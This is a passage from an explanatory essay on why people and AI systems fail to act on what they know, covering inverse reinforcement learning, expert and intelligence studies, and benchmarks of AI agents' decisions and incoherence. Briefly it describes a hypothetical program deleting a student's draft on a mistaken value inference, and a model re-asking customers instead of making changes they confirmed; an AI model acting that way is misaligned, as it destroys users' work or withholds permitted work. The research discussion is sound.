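P(person | choices) ∝ P(choices | person) × P(person)

Here "person" means one combination of values, beliefs, strength of temptation and randomness in choosing, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Before it processes any choices, the program treats all settings of each quantity within set limits as equally likely.

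In one example, a woman called Alice walks towards the vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the same chain was nearer to where she started, so if she knew about it, she probably didn't set out for a doughnut. The program allows for a form of present bias that, in its simplest version, divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + d. Suppose the nearer branch is two steps from the start, the café is five, and the shop she enters is two steps short of the café. If a doughnut is worth 8 to her and lunch at the café 20, the figures are:

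| Where she is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 ÷ 3 = 2.7 | 20 ÷ 6 = 3.3 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 8 | 20 ÷ 3 = 6.7 |

So she heads for the café and then gives in. With these distances, her route shows that she values lunch between two and three times as much as a doughnut. If she had no present bias and walked straight to the café, we would learn only that she valued lunch more. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives another example of how a bias can make choices more informative. An optimist risks falling into a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, while a rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger. But a bias helps the observer only if the observer knows what it is.

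In another of Evans and colleagues' examples, someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once. Their program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, whereas a version that left out present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 human judges, 54% thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues took this as support for their program, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people in general may be evenly divided.

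The judges' explanations also depended on what they already knew. Judges who knew that Alice had accurate information, and who had seen her choose the café before, rated temptation as the best explanation of her stop for a doughnut. Those without this background more often suggested that she hadn't known about the nearer branch or liked the second one better.

The method needs a list of possible biases and a formula for each. It also assumes that people are more likely to choose what they value more. Without that assumption, the method couldn't rule out the perverse person, who has the opposite values but favours options they value less, and so takes exactly the same routes. Agreement with human judges can't justify these assumptions, because the judges may share them.

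A program that assumes the wrong bias can misread a person's values and act on the mistake. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but a program that allowed only for present bias might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very small errors in the assumed link between values and behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred values.

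Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, but they still had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't exclude the perverse person, who can be equally perverse in all of them, so they also assumed either that the person plans nearly optimally or that we already know the person's values in some tasks. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network that stood in for the planner was inaccurate, and this did more harm than the learning did good.

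### Agents that store no separate values

These methods assume that an agent has a separate planner and reward. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), an essay on machine learning, argues that many trained systems don't separate the two, and that this helps make them efficient.

The makers of a delivery robot in a city with 1,000 junctions could give it a map, a destination and a route-finding program. They could then change the destination without changing anything else, but the robot would have to search for a route on every trip. Or they could train it until it had learned which way to turn at each junction to reach the depot. It would then store only 1,000 turns and look up one at a time. Storing the turns for every possible destination would take about a million entries. The essay adds that a system trained for a single goal doesn't need to learn facts irrelevant to that goal.

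*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls the second approach amortised. Reward shapes the robot's turns during training, but the robot doesn't compare outcomes when it drives. The rat that pressed the lever out of habit didn't compare outcomes either.

Suppose the company moves the depot, and the trained robot keeps driving to the old site. We could say that it wants to reach the depot but is wrong about where the depot is, or that it wants to reach the old site. But the robot contains only a list of turns, which doesn't separate the destination from the layout of the streets, so nothing inside it makes one description right and the other wrong.

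The argument does not contradict Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. A later version of *Orthogonality is expensive* explains that engineers might still be able to build a system for any goal. The essay claims that a system that can switch between arbitrary goals while it runs is expensive to build. It also treats the separation of knowledge from goals as a matter of degree, with people and powerful AI systems somewhere in the middle. Engineers can choose to increase this separation. For example, *World–Task Factorization for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a robot that keeps facts about its body and surroundings separate from the priorities of its task.

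General ability may require some separation too. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent that can handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which an observer can extract from its policy. A robot that could drive to any address on request would therefore have to contain something like a map. The proof doesn't show that such agents also store their own values separately.

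For agents with no such separation, we can still use the distinction to describe what changes their behaviour. If we push the trained robot off course, it returns to the old site, so its choices steer it there whether or not it stores a destination. Telling it the new address doesn't change where it goes, but retraining does. A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that?* suggests a similar approach to language models. There may be no definite answer to what a model wants, but we can find out which pattern of reasoning a setting brings out and how easily changing the setting disrupts it.

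The robot with only a list of turns has no knowing-doing gap, because nothing in it represents the new address. Suppose its makers add a screen that correctly tells customers the new address, while the wheels still follow the old list. The robot now has information that its steering doesn't use, and its makers could close the gap by letting the steering use it. A language model that states a rule and then breaks it is more like the robot with the screen, except that nobody has a diagram of how the model's parts connect.

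## Whether intelligence narrows the gap in people

Putting more information on the delivery robot's screen wouldn't change where it drives. To study whether people act better when they know more, researchers have compared experts with similar people who lack their expertise. To study whether people act better when they are better at reasoning, they have compared people with higher and lower scores on intelligence tests.

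### Doctors as patients

If patients skip useful treatments mainly because they don't understand them, doctors should make much better patients than other people. Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2019), in *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, tested this with ten years of records from the US military health system, which include nearly 35,000 military doctors. They compared the care that doctors and other officers received, focusing on treatments that medical opinion clearly favours or clearly rejects. Officers on active duty pay nothing for treatment, so cost should not affect the comparison.

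| Care | Recommended | Average | Difference for doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray before a low-risk operation | 0% | 10% | About 2 points lower |
| Days covered by blood-pressure medicine in the first year | 100% | 72% | 1.9 points higher |
| All the recommended yearly checks for diabetes | 100% | About 58% | No clear difference |
| Statins for at least 80% of the year, in heart disease | 100% | About 47% | No clear difference |

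Blood pressure medicine is the most telling case because patients have to keep refilling the prescription themselves. On average, they had no supply for 27.7% of the year. Being a doctor reduced that by 1.9 percentage points, or about 7% of the gap. For the various types of unnecessary care, Frakes and colleagues found that doctors' extra knowledge generally closed less than a fifth of the gap between actual and recommended rates.

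Doctors did not receive noticeably more useful care than other officers. They should have if they were sicker or fonder of medicine, so such differences probably aren't hiding an effect of knowledge on unnecessary care. The researchers also compared doctors' families with other officers' families, who probably differ less in health and working hours, and again found mostly small effects.

These results limit how much ignorance can explain, but they don't show what explains the rest. A hospital may order a blood test before every cataract operation, so the patient's knowledge doesn't affect the decision. When a doctor runs out of blood-pressure pills, we can't tell from the records whether they forgot to refill the prescription, minded the side effects more than a distant risk of a stroke, or had a good reason to stop.

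Knowledge seems to matter more when using it takes no effort. Frakes and colleagues cite a study by Bronnenberg and others in which pharmacists chose a generic headache medicine about 91% of the time, compared with about 74% for the average shopper. If the generic is the better buy, pharmacists made about two-thirds fewer mistakes. The pharmacists only had to choose once, at the shelf, between two boxes containing the same drug, and didn't have to remember anything the next day or give up anything they enjoyed.

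### Families with a doctor

In Sweden, doctors and their close family follow medical guidelines less often than other people do. In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022) examined 63 guidelines on prescription drugs, using national records of 5.9 million people. About 149,000 of them were doctors or had a doctor as a partner, parent or child. Patients outside this group followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time. The rate for similar patients in the group was 3.8 percentage points lower.

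The difference grew with expertise. It was 8.4 points for doctors themselves, 1.8 points for their close relatives when the researchers excluded doctors, and 0.9 points when they also counted nurses and pharmacists as experts.

Income doesn't explain why doctors' families follow guidelines less. They are rich, and people connected to well-paid occupations tend to follow guidelines more. Adjusting for earlier illness also made little difference. People close to a doctor take more prescription drugs, perhaps because they can get them more easily, which could explain why they take drugs that guidelines advise against. But their adherence was also 2.9 points lower for drugs that guidelines recommend, compared with 3.4 points lower for drugs to avoid.

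Finkelstein and colleagues think some of these patients knew enough to see when a guideline didn't serve them. Guidelines are rules of thumb, so a doctor may be right to make an exception. If this explains the difference, it should be larger where the evidence behind the guideline is weaker. For drugs in pregnancy it was, at 2.3 points for drugs that women should use only when clearly needed and 1.2 points for drugs they should not take at all. But among guidelines for older people and for particular illnesses, the difference was 3.7 points where the evidence was weaker and 3.4 where it was strongest, a gap that could be chance. Justified exceptions are therefore probably only part of the explanation. The researchers also cite evidence that patients do worse when doctors depart from prescribing guidelines, which suggests that some experts are overconfident.

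The largest difference, 5.2 points, was for antibiotics. These guidelines recommend starting with a drug that attacks a narrow range of bacteria, mainly because overuse of broader drugs breeds resistance that harms everyone. Suppose the broader drug gives the patient 1 more unit of benefit but does 3 units of harm to other people. A patient who knows little takes whatever the doctor prescribes. A patient who understands the trade-off and cares mostly about getting well can ask for the broader drug. She acts on what she knows, and she departs from the guideline because her values differ from those of the people who wrote it. Whether she has a knowing-doing gap depends on what she professes. She would have one if, for instance, she were a doctor who lectures others about resistance.

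Experts did slightly better in one study and slightly worse in the other, perhaps because the American study looked mostly at care that doctors agree on. Both studies suggest that understanding medical advice does little to make patients follow it.

### Ethics professors

Professors of ethics spend their careers studying what people ought to do. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) reports a 2009 survey of 198 of them, 208 other philosophers, and 167 professors in other departments. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked the professors how good or bad various actions were, then asked what they did themselves. For some actions, they could check these reports.

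| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Think it is bad not to be a registered organ donor | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Are registered donors | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Think giving 10% of income to charity is good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Share of income given, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

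Ethicists held stricter opinions than professors outside philosophy, but they behaved much the same. On a score that gave one point for each of seven kinds of good behaviour, ethicists averaged 4.4, other philosophers 4.3 and other professors 4.5. The clearest exception was that 27% of ethicists said they ate no mammal meat, compared with 13% of professors outside philosophy.

Schwitzgebel and Rust consider several accounts of what moral reflection does. It might improve both opinions and conduct, or change neither. It might lead people to invent justifications for what they do anyway, which would bring their opinions into line with their conduct. Or it might lead people to moral truths that don't affect their conduct, which would widen the gap. The results for meat and organ donation fit the last account best, provided the stricter opinions are correct. But no account fits all the results.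 Ethicists who thought voting was important voted more, with a correlation of 0.36, while for professors outside philosophy the correlation was 0.01. For charity, the correlation between what professors thought a typical colleague should give and what they gave was lower for ethicists (0.33) than for professors outside philosophy (0.62).

A difference in values can explain much of this. Ethicists rated eating meat at 4.0 on average, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good) with 5 as neutral. Someone who thinks eating meat is slightly wrong but likes it a great deal isn't failing by their own standards when they eat it. Schwitzgebel has suggested elsewhere that most people aim to be about as good as those around them rather than good by an absolute standard. If so, an ethicist who concludes that everyone should give more to charity will keep giving about as much as their colleagues do.

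The results for e-mail look more like a failure of integration. More than four-fifths of each group thought it was bad not to answer students' messages. The researchers then sent the professors up to three messages that appeared to come from students. Of 122 professors who received all three and said they answered every student, only 31% replied to all three. Professors who thought not replying was bad answered 63% of the messages, and the rest answered 61%. A reply takes a minute, so most of those who didn't send one had probably overlooked the message or put it off. Some, however, said later that by "student" they had meant students whose names they knew.

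The comparison assumes that ethicists would have behaved like their colleagues if they had not studied ethics. If ethics attracts people who find it hard to behave well, reflection may have brought their behavior up to the average. Much of the evidence also relies on professors' reports about themselves, although the groups seemed equally prone to flattering answers.

Later surveys mostly found similar results. In a replication with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists behaved no better than other professors on most issues, but they were more disapproving of eating meat and reported eating less of it. Hou, Ding and Yu (2024), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, found no significant difference between ethicists and other professors on most issues in mainland China. Only 368 of the 4,482 professors they approached took part, so the sample may not be representative.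 Vegetarianism may be an exception because a person can adopt it once as a rule and follow it at every meal, much like an if-then plan.

### Intelligence and patience

Doctors and ethicists know more about one subject than other officers and professors do, but they don't necessarily reason better. Evidence about reasoning comes mainly from intelligence tests. In Duncan's experiments, people with high fluid intelligence neglected fewer rules, which is one reason to expect that reasoning ability helps people act on what they know.

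Intelligence also correlates with patience. In 2008, the psychologists Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray combined 24 studies that measured both intelligence and how steeply people discount delayed rewards. More intelligent people discounted less, with an average correlation of −0.23, so intelligence accounts for about 5% of the differences in discounting between people. If we pick two people at random, the more intelligent one will be more patient about 57% of the time.

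Impatience creates a knowing-doing gap only when it takes the form of present bias, which makes people drop their own plans. A 2009 study by Stephen Burks and colleagues measured both present bias and general impatience in about 1,000 trainee truck drivers in the United States. Those with better cognitive skills were more patient when choosing between an immediate reward and a later one, and also when both rewards were delayed. The drivers owed money if they left the job early, and those who scored well, especially on a test of planning, were more likely to stay.

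Intelligence could produce these results without changing what anyone wants. Suppose an experimenter offers $60 today or $70 in a month. Waiting earns nearly 17% in a month, or more than 500% a year with compounding. Anyone who can borrow at 20% a year should take the $70, however impatient they are, because they can borrow $60 today and repay it with money to spare. Someone who sees this will look more patient than someone who doesn't, even if both care equally about next month. On this reading, intelligence helps people work out what follows from what they know.

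Money is another possible cause. People with higher scores tend to be richer, and someone who is behind on rent and can't borrow has good reason to take the $60. People who have learned to distrust promises may also doubt that the $70 will arrive. The correlation could therefore exist even if reasoning has little or no effect on the gap.

### Self-control and IQ

A 2005 study by Angela Duckworth and Martin Seligman suggests that intelligence is not enough to make people carry out their plans. The study compared self-discipline with IQ in 164 American eighth-graders, most of them about 13. They measured self-discipline in the autumn, using questionnaires for the pupils, their parents and their teachers, and a choice between a dollar now and two dollars a week later. Self-discipline explained more than twice as much of the variation in final grades as IQ did. More disciplined pupils also missed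 fewer days of school and started their homework earlier.

Some of this advantage may come from how the researchers measured success. Teachers both rated the pupils' self-discipline and graded them, and grades partly reward handing in homework on time. The pupils also attended a school with selective admissions, which narrows the range of IQ and makes IQ look less important. In a later study with Patrick Quinn and Eli Tsukayama, Duckworth found that self-control predicted changes in pupils' grades better than IQ did, but IQ better predicted changes in their standardised test scores. Grades depend on work that pupils do unsupervised over many evenings, whereas a test requires an hour or two of supervised reasoning.

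Self-control in childhood also predicts how people fare much later. Terrie Moffitt and colleagues reported in 2011 on about 1,000 New Zealanders followed from birth to age 32. Those with less self-control as children had worse health, more money trouble and more criminal convictions, even after allowing for intelligence and social class. In a separate group of 500 pairs of British siblings, the sibling with less self-control did worse, though both had grown up in the same family.

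Single tests of self-control predict later outcomes less well. In the marshmallow test, a young child can eat one treat now or wait for two. Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan repeated it in 2018 with a larger and more varied sample. Children who waited longer at about age four still tended to have higher achievement at 15, but the link was half as strong as in the original research, and it shrank by two-thirds when the researchers controlled for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability. So part of what looks like self-control in a young child is intelligence, or the effect of a home where adults keep their promises.

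These studies support the view that seeing what is best and doing it are partly separate abilities. They don't show which family of explanations is right, because "self-control" covers both. A pupil who starts homework late may forget about it, find it more unpleasant than other pupils do, or not care about grades. Parents and teachers who fill in a questionnaire see the same late homework in each case.

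### Biases that intelligence does not reduce

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied which errors clever people avoid. In seven studies published together in 2008, they gave university students problems known to produce biased answers and compared the results with the students' scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Many of the best-known biases were unrelated to the scores. These included the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it, and framing effects, in which different wordings of the same facts lead to different choices. In a further experiment, students with higher scores did better at other problems, such as judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is unbelievable.

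Stanovich and West explain the pattern by what a person needs to avoid an error. They must have learned the relevant rule, notice that it applies, and be able to work through it even when an easier answer is tempting. Intelligence helps most with the last of these. Suppose one group of shoppers rates beef labeled "75% lean" and another rates the same beef labeled "25% fat". Everyone in both groups can subtract 25 from 100, but nothing prompts them to, so being quick at arithmetic is no advantage. If each shopper sees both labels, they have a reason to compare them, and those who reason well are more likely to give consistent answers.

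By the same reasoning, greater intelligence would have helped Schwarz in his chess game more than it would have helped Egan's friend on the stairs.

Some of these biases may not be errors of reasoning. In a related study, Stanovich and West found that American students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than an equally dangerous American car from German roads. Cognitive ability made no difference to this bias. The students may not have noticed that they were applying a double standard, but they may also have cared more about American lives and American car makers, and better reasoning would not remove that preference.

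University students also have a fairly narrow range of ability, which makes correlations look smaller than they really are. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later built a broad test of rational thinking, and total scores correlated strongly with cognitive ability, partly because the test includes many problems in probability and scientific reasoning. So the finding that clever people are no more rational than others holds for particular biases and shouldn't be extended to rational thinking as a whole.

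Intelligence doesn't seem to help people notice their own biases. Most people think they are less prone to bias than others are, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot, and a person who underestimates her own biases sees no reason to guard against them. In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich described several classic biases to students and asked how likely they and their fellow students were to show them. Students with higher cognitive ability had a blind spot at least as large as other students', and if anything slightly larger. Students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves, though a clever student might still be right to think she is less biased than her classmates.

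## Whether capability narrows the gap in AI systems

Developers can measure how much a mistake harms an AI system's performance and keep training the system until it makes that mistake less often, whereas a student prone to the sunk-cost effect may never find out how much it harms her. This is a reason to expect capability to narrow the gap in AI systems even where intelligence does little to narrow it in people.

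### Whether training removes inconsistency

The best-known argument for this starts with an agent that anyone can exploit. Suppose a program prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C, then B, then A again. The program accepts each time and ends up with A and £3 less. Philosophers call this a money pump.

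Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable AI systems will tend to lose such weaknesses, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has made similar arguments. On this view, training, competition and the system's own efforts to improve itself all work against anything that makes it do worse by its own standards, so a sufficiently capable system will choose more or less as expected utility theory recommends. The argument draws on theorems by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) summarises these theorems as showing that agents that satisfy certain axioms of rationality behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

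If the argument is right, many knowing-doing gaps should close. The model in Okcu and colleagues' maze wasted a move whenever it walked into a wall it could describe, so training that rewards reaching the goal quickly should discourage such moves.

Critics point out that the theorems behind the argument describe agents that already satisfy the axioms and don't show that a capable agent will come to satisfy them. Elliott Thornley has pointed out that an agent with no settled preference between some options can protect itself without satisfying the axioms, by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Rohin Shah has argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can cover whole histories. The program that lost £3 might be maximising a function that rewards swapping, just as the self-approver in the umbrella example gets a utility of 1 whatever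 he does. We can't predict anything from the argument without assuming something about what the agent cares about.

An inconsistency also has to do some harm before anything will remove it. If no trader ever offers the program three swaps in a row, its circular preferences do no harm and nothing in training pushes it to change them. The argument therefore best supports the modest conclusion that training tends to close gaps that reduce reward in the situations it covers.

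### What an agent must represent to do well

Nayebi asks what a capable agent must represent, rather than what preferences it must have. In his set-up, an evaluator offers the agent bets about what would follow from its actions. For a delivery robot, a bet might be whether turning left twice from here leads to the depot. The robot bets yes or no, makes the turns, and succeeds if it bet correctly. Nayebi measures how much of the achievable success it gives up:

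regret = 1 − V ÷ V*

V is the chance that the agent succeeds, and V* is the chance with the best possible bet. If the agent makes the worse bet a fraction w of the time, this becomes:

regret = w × 4m ÷ (1 + 2m)

Here m is how far the probability of "yes" is from one half. Suppose two left turns lead to the depot 90% of the time, because a road is sometimes closed. Always betting "yes" is best and succeeds 90% of the time. A robot that bets "no" 10% of the time succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so its regret is about 9%. Conversely, a robot whose regret on such bets is only 1% must bet "no" about 1.1% of the time.

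A related theorem concerns memory. Suppose two junctions look identical, and turning left twice leads to the depot 90% of the time from one and 10% of the time from the other. A robot with no record of how it arrived must make the same bet at both. Whichever bet it makes, it succeeds half the time on average instead of the possible 90%, a regret of 44%. A robot that does better must remember something that distinguishes the junctions.

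Richens and colleagues had already proved that agents able to handle many goals must have learned a model of their surroundings. Nayebi's theorems also cover agents that do well only on average, choose partly at random, or see only part of their surroundings.

The agent needs to know only enough to bet correctly. To bet correctly on rain at even odds, it has to know whether rain is more likely than not. That isn't enough to decide whether to take the umbrella, which is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. Nayebi proves that simple yes-or-no bets don't in general reveal an agent's probabilities, even if it always bets correctly. An evaluator can estimate them by offering the agent a choice between the bet and lotteries with various known chances of winning, and seeing at what chance the agent switches.

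An agent with low regret has little or no knowing-doing gap on the bets in question, since it can do well only if its knowledge controls its choices. But the theorems assume low regret and don't predict that training will produce it. They also don't determine what the agent values, because the evaluator sets the goals. A robot that wants to deliver parcels and a robot that wants high scores need the same knowledge of the streets to win the same bets. Without the bets, they might drive to different places, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

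### Eighteen systems that read and choose

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, October 2026) compared what 18 AI systems knew about a situation with what they chose to do in it. Seventeen are fast systems that score a list of possible actions in one pass and write no reasoning. The other, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, reasons before it answers.

Each system faced 19,663 situations from sources such as simulated household tasks, text games and customer-service cases. Each situation consisted of a goal, a history of what the agent had done and seen, any rules that applied, and every action the agent was allowed to take. Li and colleagues asked the system to choose the next action. They also asked factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying. They asked each question separately so that no answer could influence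 another.

The results for three of the systems were:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations in which it got every fact right | 64% | 89% | 94% |
| Wrong actions when it got every fact right | 37% | 17% | 10% |
| Wrong actions when it got some fact wrong | 53% | 32% | 30% |
| Share of all its wrong actions that came with every fact right | 56% | 81% | 85% |

As the systems become more accurate, the rate in the second row falls and the share in the last row rises. In 1,000 situations, Qwen3.5-9B chose wrongly 239 times when it had every fact right and 191 times when it had some fact wrong. For GPT-6.1, the numbers were 99 and 17. GPT-6.1 made about 90% fewer mistakes with a misread fact but only about 60% fewer with every fact right, so mistakes with every fact right made up a larger share of its total.

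Much of the rise in the share of mistakes that follow a correct reading is arithmetic. If a system gets every fact right in 94% of situations, and misreading doesn't make it more likely to choose wrongly, 94% of its mistakes will follow a correct reading. GPT-6.1's share is lower, at 85%, because it is about three times as likely to choose wrongly when it has misread something. Li and colleagues conclude that reading correctly and acting wrongly is the characteristic failure of strong systems. That is true of the share, but the rate at which systems choose wrongly after reading correctly is a better measure of whether they act on what they know.

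The rate doesn't fall consistently as systems read situations more accurately. Torchcast-27B got every fact right in 86% of situations, more often than any other system sold or released as a fast decision model, but it still chose wrongly in 30% of those situations. The three systems in the table differ in size, training and how they produce an answer, so the fall from 37% to 10% doesn't isolate the effect of size.

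GPT-6.1's 10% is probably too high. In three simulators, Li and colleagues calculated exactly how each choice marked wrong would have affected the rest of the task. When GPT-6.1 had every fact right, 34% of its choices marked wrong were as good as the approved action in one simulator, 64% in another and 96% in the third. The answer key had listed only some of the best actions.

Some of GPT-6.1's other mistakes in the customer-service cases look like a difference in values. In 16.7% of cases where the approved action was to use a tool, typically to make a change the customer had just confirmed, it wrote back to the customer instead. Four of the other systems did this in 2.8% to 7.0% of cases. Li and colleagues attribute this to a preference for caution rather than to misreading. A company might dislike the delay, but a system that would rather ask again than risk changing the wrong booking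 may be using everything it knows.

### Letting code combine the answers

In ordinary situations, a system can answer every factual question correctly and still lack a fact nobody asked about. Li and colleagues therefore constructed 1,200 situations in which the answers were enough to determine the action. Each had four rules in order, and the system had to apply the first whose condition held. Suppose the first rule is to arrange a return if a parcel has been delivered, the second is to give a refund if the item is damaged, and the history contains evidence of both. A system that gives a refund has acted on a true fact but skipped the first rule.

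The researchers tried two repairs. In one, they gave the system its earlier answers along with the history and asked it to choose again. In the other, ordinary code applied the rules to those answers, so the system did not make a choice.

| System | Correct from the history alone | Correct with its own answers added | Correct when code applied the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
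| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Clef | 59.3% | 74.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.4% | 76.7% | 96.5% |

JEV also chose correctly every time when it was given the facts without the history. It could find the facts and apply the rules separately, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. Adding the same number of irrelevant facts made JEV slightly worse, so the improvement didn't come from the extra text. In half of its mistakes, JEV skipped an earlier rule for a later one that also applied. In most of the others, it acted on a true fact that none of the rules mentioned, much as the man who meant to pay his bills acted on a real email.

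Some systems had almost no such gap. Gemma chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the history alone, without writing any reasoning. GPT-6.1, the best system overall, chose correctly 92.8% of the time. Its own answers didn't help, because most of its mistakes came from getting a relevant fact wrong, which was not why JEV failed.

The code does the step that the models do poorly, so the models themselves get no better at acting on what they know. It also works only where someone can write down the rules. A factual question directs a system's attention to a fact, as a question about power cuts would have done for Egan's friend. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer doesn't prove that the system used the fact when it chose, and that their tests don't show what happens inside it.

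These repairs helped much less in ordinary situations. Supplying correct answers to the factual questions raised accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points for all but two systems. In the household tasks, giving JEV a list of facts chosen to help with the decision raised its accuracy by 5 points, but telling it its next sub-goal, such as fetching a particular object, raised it by 16. JEV could identify the right sub-goal itself in only two-thirds of cases. Much of what it lacked was a plan, which it would have had to work out, as Schwarz would have had to work out his opponent's replies.

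Some mistakes were still clear failures to use knowledge. In 37% of its mistakes on these tasks, JEV gave the right facts and the right sub-goal when asked separately. In another test, the researchers changed one entry in a customer's record so that company policy called for a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every question about the changed records correctly, but they switched to another action in only 22% to 57% of the matched cases, depending on the system. Gemma's near-perfect score on the ordered rules evidently didn't carry over to every case where it had to use a fact.

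Each of these tests involves a single decision from a stored history. An agent carrying out the whole task might notice and correct a wrong decision, or make further mistakes based on it.

### An older finding about combining facts

Researchers had measured a similar failure in earlier language models. A model may correctly state that Frida Kahlo was born in Mexico and that Mexico's calling code is 52, but give the wrong answer when asked for the calling code of the country where she was born. In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap. They defined it as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, counting only those where it answers both simpler questions correctly. This is a rate, like the second row of the table for the 18 systems.

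Press and colleagues found that the gap stayed at about 40% as model size increased in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Larger models recalled many more single facts, but their ability to combine facts grew more slowly. A developer who tested only single facts would have seen steady progress and missed that the gap wasn't narrowing.

The gap did narrow when the models wrote out the simpler questions and answered them before giving a final answer. Each fact was then in the model's context when the model needed it, much as JEV's own answers were when it chose a second time.

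The falling rate among Li and colleagues' systems doesn't contradict this older result. GPT-3's models differed mainly in size, while the newer systems also differ in their training and get the facts in the prompt, so they don't have to recall them. Together, the results suggest that size alone may do little to help models combine facts, and that training and written reasoning can help more. Written reasoning isn't always enough, though, because Schmied and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model often worked out the right button and then pressed another.

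### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI could go wrong by whether a system would make the same mistake if it tried again. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should produce the same bad outcome each time, while one that pursues no consistent goal should produce outcomes that vary.

They separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

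error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the system's average result and the right one. Variance is how far individual results spread around that average. Suppose three agents manage the stock of an importer that should order 100 units, and each makes the same decision many times:

| Orders, equally often | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
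| 110 every time | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 or 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 or 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

The agents in the top two rows are equally inaccurate, but only one repeats the same mistake. Hägele and colleagues call the figure in the last column error-incoherence. They estimated it by running each model at least 30 times on every question. For multiple-choice questions, they replaced squared differences with a similar measure for probabilities.

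### The survey behind the idea

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, proposed in 2023 that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. His evidence was a survey of about 15 people he knew. Four of them listed 60 AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. One group then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. He told the second group to judge coherence by how well an entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of a single fixed goal, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

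Entities that one group ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent by the other group. The same pattern appeared among living creatures, AI models and organisations. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the participants his hypothesis, and no one was asked to rank both qualities, so they couldn't simply have been agreeing with him.

But the participants were few, had similar backgrounds, and disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have confused being incoherent with being hard to understand. A sea anemone does little, and its need for food and safety explains most of its behavior. A person has many more aims, and may pursue them sensibly in ways that look contradictory to an observer who doesn't know those aims.

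### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

In the newer study, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, and repairs to real software.

Their clearest finding is that variance made up a larger share of a model's error when the model wrote more reasoning or took more actions. This is partly because models reason longer about harder questions. To control for difficulty, the researchers split each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. Length may be a symptom rather than a cause, since a model may keep writing because it has lost its way.

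Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a different effect. It improved accuracy and, for most of the models, slightly reduced the share of error due to variance.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. In larger Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions but tended to make up a larger share on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate on both, but on hard questions their bias shrank faster than their variance. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest general-knowledge questions. In their online summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

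The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, their bias again fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. But every training example pointed towards the same objective, so the networks had no wrong goal to learn, and the result is weak evidence about systems whose training might teach them one.

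Averaging several attempts reduces variance without changing bias. If the agent that orders 100 or 120 units averages four separate decisions, its variance falls from 100 to 25 and its error falls from 200 to 125, but it still orders too much on average. Averaging is also of limited use to an agent that acts in the world, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

### Bias is not the same as different values

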